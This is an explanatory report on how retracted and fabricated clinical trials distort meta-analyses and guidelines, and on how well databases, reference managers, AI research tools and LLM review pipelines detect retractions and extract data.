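The percentages allow for the fact that one trial or review often accounts for several meta-analyses. They apply only to meta-analyses that contain a retracted trial.

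Some of these changes are trivial. A pooled odds ratio that moves from 0.99 to 1.01 has changed direction, but the difference is too small to matter to patients. Removing any trial, sound or not, also tends to widen the confidence interval, which can be enough to make a result lose significance. Significance changed about as often when journals had retracted trials for reasons unrelated to their data (16.0%) as when the data were the problem (15.7%). Part of the effect is therefore probably due to losing a trial from a small pool, but the study did not remove sound trials for comparison.

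Journals had retracted every trial in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, leaving nothing to pool. Xu and colleagues treated this as a special case of a change in both direction and significance, so these 205 may make up most of the 218 meta-analyses in which both changed.

Smaller studies had disagreed about whether retracted papers affect the results of meta-analyses. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* (2023) cites one study that found no significant change across 229 meta-analyses and another in which the results of more than half of 22 meta-analyses changed. VITALITY's figure of one in five falls between these findings and is based on far more data.

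### Why reviews with few trials suffered most

A typical meta-analysis in VITALITY contained one retracted trial, about a sixth of its trials. Removing retracted trials changed the result more often in meta-analyses with fewer trials. The odds of a change in direction were 2.63 times as high (1.29 to 5.38) for a meta-analysis of 10 trials as for one with 20 or more.

A false trial shifts a pooled result more when there are fewer other trials. Suppose a false trial with a risk ratio of 0.50 is pooled with honest trials that average 1.00, and every trial has the same weight. The pooled risk ratio is 0.79 if the false trial is one of three, 0.93 if it is one of ten and 0.97 if it is one of twenty.

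Removing retracted trials changed the direction of the effect in 11.6% of the meta-analyses of harms, compared with 8.0% for benefits. Xu and colleagues point out that side effects are usually rarer than benefits and that fewer trials report them, so chance has more influence on the estimates. A reassuring safety result from a handful of trials therefore warrants particular caution.

### From reviews to guidelines

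The 218 meta-analyses whose conclusions had changed most came from 68 reviews, 19 of them by Cochrane. The researchers searched for guidelines that had drawn on those reviews and found 157 documents, including 89 clinical practice guidelines and 42 consensus statements.

A guideline on that list may still have given good advice. One of the 68 reviews compared droperidol with granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery. With 19 trials, the risk ratio for nausea was 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), in granisetron's favour. After retractions left only three trials, the ratio fell to 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). A 2014 guideline for day surgery cited the review but did not use that result. But it stated that the safety of anti-nausea drugs was well established, based partly on "valid meta-analyses". Journals had retracted all eight of the review's trials on dizziness, a side effect of droperidol.

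A 2019 fertility guideline advised against offering aromatase inhibitors such as letrozole on their own to couples with unexplained infertility, because they were no better than an older drug, clomiphene. Removing a retracted trial changed the result of one supporting meta-analysis from no clear difference to a small advantage for letrozole, of 0.2 mature follicles per woman. That does not show that letrozole leads to more pregnancies, so the advice may still be right.

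The figure of 157 is best read as a count of documents exposed to distorted evidence, since nobody has worked out how many of their recommendations would change. The count is also incomplete, because the team searched only for guidelines in English and did not look for guidelines that cited retracted trials directly. VITALITY also left out preprints, so it would have missed the Elgazzar ivermectin trial.

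### Searching reviews for paper-mill articles

VITALITY started from retracted trials, so it does not estimate how likely a randomly chosen review is to contain one. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, instead compared the reference lists of 200,000 life-science systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024 with 10,409 retracted articles from paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell authorship.

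The computer search found 512 reviews that cited at least one of these articles. Tang and Cai read the reviews in full and found that 299 had used such an article as evidence, either in a meta-analysis or to support a finding in a narrative review. That is about one review in 670 (0.15%). Tang and Cai did not test whether the articles had changed any conclusions.

The 0.15% and VITALITY's 16% are compatible because the first is a share of all reviews and the second is a share of meta-analyses already known to contain a retracted trial. The studies also looked for different papers. Only 13% of VITALITY's trials came from paper mills, so Tang and Cai would have missed most of them, although they counted laboratory research, which VITALITY did not. Dividing VITALITY's 847 reviews by the same 200,000 reviews gives about 0.4%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different databases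 and years, and many of the 200,000 reviews were not about trials.

A third group, Zaw, Heathers and Meyerowitz-Katz (2026), got a similar result for Cochrane in *Research integrity within systematic reviews*. They found that 32 of 9,323 Cochrane reviews (0.3%) had pooled studies by authors with 24 or more entries in the Retraction Watch database. They matched authors by name, and several of the names are common Chinese names, so some of the matched studies may be by different people.

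All these figures reflect only papers that journals have already retracted. Tang and Cai found that the number of contaminated reviews rose from none in 2013 to 105 in 2023 and then fell to 65 in 2024, but the fall may only mean that journals have not yet retracted the newest articles. Many more suspect manuscripts are in circulation. Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research* describes an analysis of 53,000 papers submitted to six publishers, in which the suspect share ranged from 2% to 46% across journals.

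### What the participant data revealed

Journals can also look for false data before they publish a trial. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020.

He checked the summary figures in every manuscript. For 153 trials he also had the individual participant data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant. He coloured the cells to show duplicates, plotted the columns to find repeated sequences, and recalculated the published statistics. He called a trial a "zombie" if its data were so false that he thought a journal would have had to retract it.

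| | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With participant data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without participant data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

A published paper gives readers little data to check. Most of these manuscripts reported about five measurements taken before treatment, whereas a typical spreadsheet had more than 4,000 cells. Carlisle found blocks of copied patients in one spreadsheet only after he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. By then he had edited the paper through five revisions and the journal had published it. An uncredited medical student had made up the data in another trial, according to its authors.

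Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the same submissions. Carlisle had judged 35 (17%) of them bad enough to retract, and he had participant data for all 35. Neither their published features nor their risk of bias reliably distinguished these trials from the others. Using RoB 2, Bramley and colleagues rated 34% of the 35 at high risk of bias, compared with 44% of the trials with lesser integrity problems.

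### Can the 44% be applied to other trials?

Other papers often quote Carlisle's percentages without their denominators. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (2023) says that 44% of trials submitted to the journal had false data and that 26% were "entirely fabricated". Across all submissions, the shares were 14% and 8%. Carlisle's definition of false data also included wrong calculations, and honest mistakes are common in manuscripts. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that when the journal later requested data for all the trials it sent for review, 6 of 68 author teams (9%) found errors in their own papers before anyone else had looked.

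The 153 trials were also not a random selection. At first Carlisle asked for data only when something in a manuscript looked wrong. From early 2019 the journal routinely asked for data from trials from seven countries with many submissions: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Ioannidis (2020) calls the 153 a "biased, select sample" in the accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*.

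After the change of policy, Carlisle had spreadsheets for 108 of the 126 trials from the seven countries, and 48 (44%) of these 108 had false data. Asking only about suspicious manuscripts therefore cannot explain the high rate. The choice of countries matters more, at least for the worst trials. He judged 34 of the 108 trials to be zombies, but only one of 29 from the rest of the world, although about 40% of those 29 had some false data.

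Ioannidis nevertheless applied the rates for the seven countries to all the trials they had registered, and estimated that almost 90,000 were false. Allowing for unregistered trials, he put the total at 200,000 to 300,000. More than a fifth of the 90,000 comes from Iran, where the rate is based on four trials, three of them false. The estimate also assumes that a trial in any field of medicine is as likely to be false as one submitted to an anaesthesia journal.

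Carlisle thought his findings were probably representative of most journals. He acknowledged that the label "zombie" was his own opinion, and that he was quicker to apply it to a trial if its authors had submitted a zombie before. No second assessor checked his judgements, and Bramley and colleagues reused them. But he also sometimes found false data only on a second or third reading, and Ioannidis notes that he caught mainly crude fabrication, so he would have missed careful forgeries.

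Evidence from other specialties is inconclusive. In *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* (2023), Levayer and colleagues tested whether the groups in published spine trials resembled those expected from random allocation, and found no sign of a widespread problem. A reply, *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025), warned against concluding that the trials were genuine. Carlisle's results support this warning, since 84% of the trials with false data in his study had passed a similar test of their baseline figures.

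Also, not every submitted trial is published. When Carlisle wrote, about a third of the trials with false data had appeared in a journal, including 15 of the zombies. These trials had been published despite rejection by one journal, and a later review could pool them.

### What retraction counts leave out

Even when experts report concerns about a trial, the journal may take years to act. Between 2017 and 2024, Shivantha, Au and colleagues wrote to editors about 891 suspect papers, and *Publishers' Response to Post-Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) describes the outcomes. The estimated median time to a decision was 38 months. Of the 529 papers that were randomised trials, journals had retracted 112 and attached expressions of concern to 50, while 337 (64%) were still waiting for a decision. Editors who did decide usually agreed that something was wrong.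 Counting all types of paper, 86% of their decisions were retractions or expressions of concern, though that share may fall as they reach the less obvious cases.

Retractions also cluster around authors who have been investigated. Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, found that six authors, including Boldt, had co-written 290 of VITALITY's 1,330 trials (22%). Journals took a median of 14 years to retract those trials, compared with 16 months for the others. Once investigators catch an author, they tend to check everything that person has published, so a few authors and specialties are over-represented among retracted trials. Elsewhere, most doubtful trials carry no notice. Lyu and colleagues cite a sample of 95 trials from Cochrane reviews. Assessors had concerns about 30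 of them, but only two of those 30 had a retraction or an expression of concern.

Direct assessments of published trials give much higher figures than retraction counts, but the figures depend on the standard used. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, applied a checklist to 206 trials from reviews of Covid-19 drugs. They excluded 29% and cleared only 28%, and most of the rest were awaiting more information. The most common reason for exclusion was late or missing registration, which breaches research standards and makes changes to the trial plan harder to detect but does not show that the data are false. Keeping only the cleared trials cut the median number of trials per meta-analysis by 60% and often widened the confidence intervals, but it rarely changed the direction of the effect.

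The claim that a quarter of all trials are untrustworthy now appears in the literature as an accepted estimate. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (2026) puts the share of trials with serious flaws at about 25%, and Shivantha and colleagues consider "at least 25%" justified for trials that inform practice. They rely on Carlisle's study, Ioannidis's extrapolation and checklist exclusions in women's health. None of these sources uses a random sample of the trials in medical reviews. A better estimate would need such a sample, with participant data for every trial and more than one assessor.

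The retraction studies show that well under 1% of reviews are known to contain a retracted trial. This is a minimum, and the true share with an untrustworthy trial could be many times higher. If 5% of trials were untrustworthy and spread at random, a review of ten trials would have a 40% chance of including at least one. At 25%, the chance would be 94%. But untrustworthy trials cluster by author and subject, so many reviews will have none and a few will have many, like the pregnancy review in which screening removed 70% of the trials.

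## Checking for retractions when AI does the searching

Most untrustworthy trials have not been retracted, but those that have are the easiest to keep out of a review, because a script can check thousands of papers for retractions in minutes and nobody has to judge the science. This check matters more when AI does the searching, because language models' summaries of retracted papers often leave out the retraction.

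### What to check and when

Nearly every journal article has a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher registers, usually with the non-profit Crossref. Most medical articles also have a number in PubMed, the American government's index of medical research. The Retraction Watch database lists these identifiers for retracted papers. Crossref acquired the database in 2023 and lets anyone download it. According to TUHH Library, at Hamburg's technical university, it contains more than 63,000 retracted articles.

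University of Cincinnati Libraries' *Tips to filter out retracted articles from systematic reviews* (2026) describes a routine with three checks: at the outset, before data extraction and before submission. It relies on Zotero, a reference manager that flags papers listed by Retraction Watch, and on a browser extension that shows similar warnings. A fuller version, which doesn't depend on one program, goes like this:

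1. At import, match the DOI and PubMed number of every record against a fresh copy of the Retraction Watch data. Use the DOI of the original paper, because the retraction notice usually has its own. If a record has no identifier, compare titles and years and have a person confirm each match.
2. Before extracting and pooling data, look up each included trial again, this time on PubMed and the publisher's page as well. Most reviews include few enough trials for a person to do this by hand. Cover every report of the trial, including preprints and follow-up papers, since the notice may be on only one of them.
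3. On the day of submission, download the data again, repeat the check for every included trial, and save the date and result. Without this step, Cruciani and colleagues submitted an ivermectin review that included a preprint the server had withdrawn weeks earlier.

Matching retracted papers by title and year works fairly well. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used this method to find retracted papers in a training dataset, and 145 of 150 sampled matches were correct. Most reviewers would still want a person to check each match before dropping a trial.

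Each check should also cover expressions of concern, as *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) recommends. Journals use these notices inconsistently, so their absence is weak evidence that a trial is sound. A PubMed search limited to the type "Retracted Publication" misses them, as does a script that keeps only the rows marked "Retraction" in the Retraction Watch file.

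When the software finds a match, someone has to read the notice. Of the notices Gracia matched, 27% cited errors or unreliable results, 22% a paper mill or manipulated peer review, 11% plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication, and some gave several reasons. A duplicate report may describe real patients, but pooling both copies would count them twice. Sometimes a corrected version exists, as in 2018, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a large trial of the Mediterranean diet and published a new analysis of it.

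Cochrane now does some of this checking centrally. Cochrane (2026) announced in June that it was tagging retracted studies in CENTRAL, its database of trials. It is also matching them to the studies in its own reviews. The headline of Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* (2026) indicates that even a careful publisher of reviews had missed many retractions.

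### Which sources find the most retractions

In *Evaluating Approaches for Identifying Retracted Articles and Retraction Notices*, Bakker, Reardon and colleagues measured how well different methods work. They took 43,544 retracted publications and 27,755 notices from Retraction Watch, checked which ones each of eight databases held, and counted how many of those each method found in August 2024.

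| Method | Share of available items found |
|---|---|
| The better of two search strategies | 74.6% to 96.9%, depending on the database |
| PubMed's own labels | 94.6% |
| Embase.com's own labels | 40.6% |
| PsycINFO's own labels | 34% |
| Zotero and EndNote | rarely above 64% |

The poor result for reference managers is surprising because Zotero uses the same Retraction Watch data that supplied the test set. This may be because many records reach the program without an identifier to match. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found, however, that Zotero or EndNote would have identified every retracted article it studied. That study covered only one specialty, so the larger test is the safer guide. A team that relies on Zotero alone is likely to miss some retractions.

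Zotero's retraction warnings can also lag behind publishers. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a thread on Zotero's forum, a user describes a paper that its publisher marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. About four months later, Zotero still showed no warning. The user suspects that Zotero checks only the Retraction Watch list and misses retractions that publishers report directly to Crossref.

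Retraction labels also differ between other databases. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared 11 sources, which together listed 85,392 items as retracted, and found low agreement even on papers that the sources had in common. An older comparison, *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, found that PubMed had labelled all 150 retracted articles in the sample. Scopus had labelled half of the 146 it held, and CINAHL, a nursing database, had labelled none of its 23.

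OpenAlex, a free catalogue that many AI tools search, did much better. Gracia found that it flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. But journals had retracted all of them at least two years earlier, so the result doesn't show how quickly OpenAlex flags new retractions. A reviewer worried about a trial in a fast-moving field needs to check the publisher's page.

### How a notice gets lost

A retraction notice is usually a separate article with its own title and database record. Napier's library guide lists one PubMed filter for retracted papers and another for the notices. Someone searching for trials of a drug finds the paper, but learns of the retraction only if the database has linked the two records or labelled the paper as retracted.

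Publishers also word and place their notices differently. In *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), Caitlin Bakker says that retracted papers "can be marked as such in very different ways". Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database, helped to draw up a recommended practice for displaying these notices. The standards organisation NISO published the practice in 2024, but it will not fix the older records.

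Copies of a retracted paper may also not show the retraction. A preprint has its own DOI, so a notice on the journal version may never appear on it. A PDF downloaded before the retraction won't be updated. Even new downloads may not be marked as retracted. Bakker, Boughton and colleagues cite a study in which only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine had a watermark.

The library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre tested whether AI research tools flag retractions, using a breast cancer paper that a journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that the publisher and PubMed showed clear warnings. SciSpace supplied what looked like the original PDF, and when the librarians asked its chat assistant about a retraction, it replied that the paper did not discuss this. Consensus showed no warning but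 linked to the publisher's page, which did. Elicit gave no warning in its summary, although its linked PDF had a retraction stamp on every page.

Tools like these typically use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches an index and passes the papers it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. That answer can omit a retraction even when the index records it. Aaron Tay, a librarian in Singapore, ran tests with two retracted papers, one whose retraction was widely discussed and one whose retraction was obscure. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay reports that the search page of a tool called scite labelled the widely discussed paper as retracted, but its assistant summarised the findings without mentioning the retraction. Another tool, Undermind, mentioned a retraction only when the title it had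 stored contained the word "RETRACTED".

Tay also uploaded a retracted paper to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both summarised it without a warning, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" printed across the page. These were single tests of 2025 models, but they suggest that a visible stamp is not enough to prompt a warning when the user asks only for a summary.

#### What models learn in training

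A model that answers without searching depends on its training data, which stop at a cutoff date and often lack retraction notices. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. That percentage is approximate because a single AI model checked the sample and people reviewed little of its work.

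Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether three models could identify retracted papers from their training. He chose 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted well before the models' training cutoffs. He gave each model the title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted the paper. GPT OSS 120B correctly answered yes for 29 papers (18%), Gemma 3 27B for 25 and DeepSeek R1 for 19. All three wrongly answered no for 125 of the 161, so polling them together would not have helped much.

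The models often answered that nothing in the abstract suggested a retraction, as if they had searched the text instead of recalling the paper. When they did recognise a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reasons for it. They rarely reported a retraction for a sound article (about 0.1% of scorable answers), but some of these false alarms included a detailed, invented retraction notice. The test shows how little these models remember, but it does not apply to a model that looks the paper up online.

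Models do much better when given the missing fact, at least when the question is about that fact. In a separate experiment with errors in European laws, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. Tay's stamped PDF also had a label, but he had asked for a summary, not whether the paper had been retracted. A pipeline should therefore use ordinary code to remove or flag retracted trials before any text reaches the model.

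### The JMIR test of nine free tools

The broadest comparison of AI tools is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. It tested the free versions of six general-purpose chatbots and three research tools using 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited in Retraction Watch's ranking and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025.

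The researchers asked five questions about each article. In the first two, they used keywords from the retracted paper to ask for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles. In the other three, they asked the tool to summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. They asked all 675 questions twice between June and September 2025. Two of the researchers rated every answer as correct or incorrect.

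| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Topic overviews with the retracted article unflagged (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repeating the question (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 (53%) | 3 (20%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude | 7 (47%) | 6 (40%) | 12 (16%) |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) | 2 (3%) |
| Gemini | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) | 12 (16%) |
| Perplexity | 5 (33%) | 6 (40%) | 17 (23%) |
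| Microsoft Copilot | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 8 (11%) |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 (40%) | 19 (25%) |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 (40%) | 8 (11%) |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 (53%) | 7 (9%) |

Fifteen articles are too few to rank the chatbots reliably. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT 5's score runs from about 30% to 75%, and Copilot's from about 11% to 52%. The gap between the chatbots and the research tools is less likely to be due to chance, since the chatbots were fully correct in 36 of 90 cases and the research tools in none of 45. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on stored databases that their makers do not update often enough, but did not test this.

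The topic overviews matter most to a reviewer because they come closest to a literature search. A tool passed this part if it left out the retracted article for any reason, including failing to find it. Copilot's low error rate may therefore reflect good filtering or a poor search. The researchers later added a control group of sound articles, and the tools found up to 90% of them, but this later test used newer versions of the tools.

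The scoring was strict. An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it had been retracted counted as wrong, which is reasonable for a reviewer who needs a yes or no. One wrong answer in five was enough to fail an article. The researchers also used ChatGPT 4 to generate keywords for articles that had none, which may have favoured the ChatGPT models.

The choice of articles limits the result more than the scoring does. Thirteen of the 15 were medical, but only the Mediterranean diet study was a randomised trial. Most of the others were laboratory studies, surveys or observational research. The ten most cited include Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on vaccination and autism, perhaps the best-known retraction in medicine. A chatbot can learn about such retractions from many web pages, but far fewer discuss an obscure trial. Ai2 ScholarQA, which was not in the Graz study, did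 well on Tay's famous paper but summarised the obscure one with no warning.

### What the research tools do about retractions

Some companies changed their products while the Graz researchers were collecting data. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked several tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning a retraction. Christian Salem, a co-founder of Consensus, said the company had lacked good retraction data "until recently" and now combined several sources, including Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited 5. The Graz study used the July version of Consensus, so its results may not show the full effect of the change.

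Elicit told the magazine that it removed papers flagged by OpenAlex and was still adding other sources. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes ScholarQA, said its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity said only that it did not claim to be completely accurate. These statements date from 2025, so a team that plans to rely on one of these tools should ask its developer again and test the tool with a few recently retracted trials from the team's own field.

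OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, has a mixed record. In a preprint of the Graz study, Labenbacher and colleagues report that it did well in topic overviews but was fully correct for only 2 of the 13 articles within its scope. In 2026 the company added a feature that grades the evidence behind each answer from A to D. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the grade depends on study design, consistency, precision and how directly the evidence applies. These criteria are close to GRADE's and have the same gap, so a fabricated randomised trial with a large sample would help an answer get an A unless another part of the system had already removed the trial.

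Tay found that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude retracted papers from their answers, and he recommends this as the default. OpenAI's and Gemini's general web research modes flagged both of his test papers because they found Retraction Watch's coverage of them. Current models search the web routinely, which gives some reason to expect better results from them. But the tests of retraction handling described here all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

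Comparisons of these products need a retraction check as well. A Canadian library journal published an assessment of Elicit, SciSpace and Consensus for literature reviews, then retracted it (*Retraction*, 2026).

### References that do not exist

A retracted reference is a real paper that readers should no longer rely on, so it needs a different check from an invented reference, often called a hallucinated reference, which doesn't exist. An invented paper is not in any list of retractions, so a script that treats "no match" as "not retracted" will pass it. Before looking up retractions, the software should confirm that the identifier leads to a real record and that the title, authors and year agree with the citation.

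Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, counted the two problems separately. They took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one.

| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that recognised a retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 (80%) | 46 (49%) | 5 (5%) |
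| Grok 3 | 69 (74%) | 32 (34%) | 15 (16%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 (1%) | 0 | 82 (88%) |

DeepSeek rarely found the paper at all and usually made one up, so counting only retracted papers would make it look like the safest of the three models. It also made up papers for all 20 questions about sound papers, so the retractions were not the cause. The newest of the three models, Grok 3, came out in February 2025, and some tools that retrieve papers before answering invent far fewer references. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the cited papers supported the answers.

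Invented references have spread into published research. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet* in 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers rose tenfold, with the steepest increase starting in mid-2024.

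Fake references are still a small share of all references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, or about one in 24,000. The true number is probably higher. Practical Neurology notes that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier and did not measure how many fakes its software missed. The researchers could not determine the cause, but listed careless use of AI, paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possibilities.

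The risk of invented references in a systematic review depends on where the records come from. A search exported from PubMed contains only papers that PubMed has indexed. Invented references are more likely to enter when someone asks a chatbot for additional trials or has a model write the background section without looking up sources. Reviewers also look for trials in the reference lists of other papers, which may now include trials that never existed.

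### What a perfect retraction check would miss

Even a pipeline that found every retraction notice on the day the journal issued it would include trials that journals retract later. Bakker, Boughton and colleagues cite a study of 587 systematic reviews and guidelines that had cited retracted randomised trials. Only 135 of the citations came after the retraction, so checking on the day of submission could have prevented at most about a quarter of them. Because retractions take time, checks work worst for new treatments, whose trials nobody has had time to question.

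Other trials stay in the literature despite serious doubts, as Boldt's older starch trials did. A response in The BMJ reports on 157 questioned trials. More than five years later, journals had retracted 22 of them. Those 22 had 289 citations in systematic reviews, guidelines and consensus statements, while the other 135 had 1,989. So 87% of the citations were to trials that even a perfect search for retractions would not have flagged.

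The Harbour trial would also pass a retraction check, because nobody has reported it. Checking for expressions of concern as well would help only a little, since hardly any of the trials that Weeks and colleagues removed from Cochrane's pregnancy reviews had a retraction notice or an expression of concern.

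## Screening and data extraction by language models

After passing the retraction check, the Harbour trial would go through screening and data extraction. Otto-SR, a review pipeline from a team led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto, does both with language models. In its developers' tests, it missed fewer eligible studies and copied data more accurately than human reviewers did. The developers treated the published reports as accurate, so their tests could not show whether a pipeline would detect a trial that never took place.

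### From search results to a table of data

Otto-SR starts from a file of search results, so someone still has to search the databases. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a summary of the otto-SR project, reports that GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and then the full texts. The Harbour trial would pass both stages.

Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs into Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and tables. A third model, o3-mini, then fills in the data table. Once it has entered the Harbour trial's deaths and group sizes, the trial is ready to pool.

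An error in one step carries over to the next. If the conversion shifts a column in a table of results, the extraction model may accurately copy a number from the wrong group. Sometimes the conversion itself fails. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) used Adobe's software to process the reports of 290 trials. It could not extract the text properly for eight trials because their reports had too many pages.

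As of 2026, UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for librarians, lists the tool as not publicly released, so outside researchers have had little chance to test it. The three models are also old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

### What the developers measured

Cao and his colleagues describe four phases of testing in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint they posted in June 2025 and have since revised.

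| Phase | Material | Otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement of 0.98 on RoB 2, and 0.95 and 0.74 on two other tools | Not compared |
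| Reproducing and updating reviews | 146,276 records from 12 Cochrane reviews | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies |

The people in the first two phases were graduate-level researchers, and those in the last phase were the reviews' original authors. The risk-of-bias figures are values of Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement. AC2 tends to stay high when most studies get the same rating, so these figures are not comparable with the kappa of 0.16 mentioned earlier for experienced reviewers.

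The Cochrane reviews averaged about 12,000 records and 10 eligible studies each. At the error rates in the table, otto-SR would miss one eligible study in every three reviews of that size, while the human researchers would miss nearly two in each. Both would also let through well over 200 ineligible papers per review, which someone would have to exclude.

How impressive this looks depends on the human reviewers used for comparison. Elicit, which sells an AI tool for reviews, reports 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity for its own abstract screening, compared with 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity for pairs of human reviewers. That human sensitivity is 16 points higher than in the otto-SR test, probably because the tasks differed. Reviewers who have only an abstract tend to keep anything doubtful, so they miss little but pass many irrelevant papers. The otto-SR test compared screening decisions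 with the reviews' final selection, made after full-text reading.

Models also differ in how many eligible studies they find. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, two models found at least 90% of the eligible studies from titles and abstracts, but a third, Qwen 2.5, found as few as 77%. Qwen 2.5 also cut the reading the most, by 76% to 99%, so a team that chose its model by time saved would have picked the one that missed the most studies.

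Otto-SR's 93.1% extraction accuracy means about 7 errors in every 100 data points, compared with 20 for people. Studies had nine data points on average, so if the errors fell at random, about half of the studies that otto-SR extracted would contain at least one error, versus nearly nine in ten of those that people extracted.

An accuracy score counts every error equally, but some errors affect a review's results far more than others. Recording the wrong country for a trial doesn't change the pooled result. But if a model swaps the drug and placebo deaths in the larger of the two honest trials from the Harbour example, the pooled risk ratio for those two trials moves from 0.85 to 1.03.

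### The limits of a reference standard

To score a model, researchers need a set of correct answers, called the reference standard. For screening, Cao and colleagues used the original reviews' decisions after full-text screening, but those decisions contain mistakes. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) notes that reviewers usually determine a paper's eligibility only if it passes an initial screen of its title and abstract. If they wrongly discard an eligible trial at that stage, the reference standard lists it as ineligible, and a model is scored as correct only if it makes the same mistake.

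Otto-SR's own results give an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the original reviewers could have found all 114 studies eligible for the 12 Cochrane reviews, rather than the 64 they did find. A program that found exactly those 64 would have a measured sensitivity of 100%, despite missing 44% of the eligible studies.

For extraction and risk of bias, the team had blinded adjudicators check the original reviews' answers before using them as the reference. Blinded adjudicators usually do not know whether an answer came from a person or from software. Their checks remove many of the original reviewers' mistakes, which would otherwise count against a model that got the answer right. Kataoka and colleagues had a related problem because some of their reference values came from direct requests to the trials' authors and were not in the papers, so no model could have found them there.

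Comparing two models can help find doubtful reference answers. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, two language models judged whether each paper extended an existing disease model. They agreed with each other 87.1% of the time but with the human reference only 77.6% and 80.0% of the time. The human answers may have been wrong, but the models may also have misread the papers in the same way. Thelwall's three models, for example, agreed on the wrong answer for 125 of 161 retracted papers.

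### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

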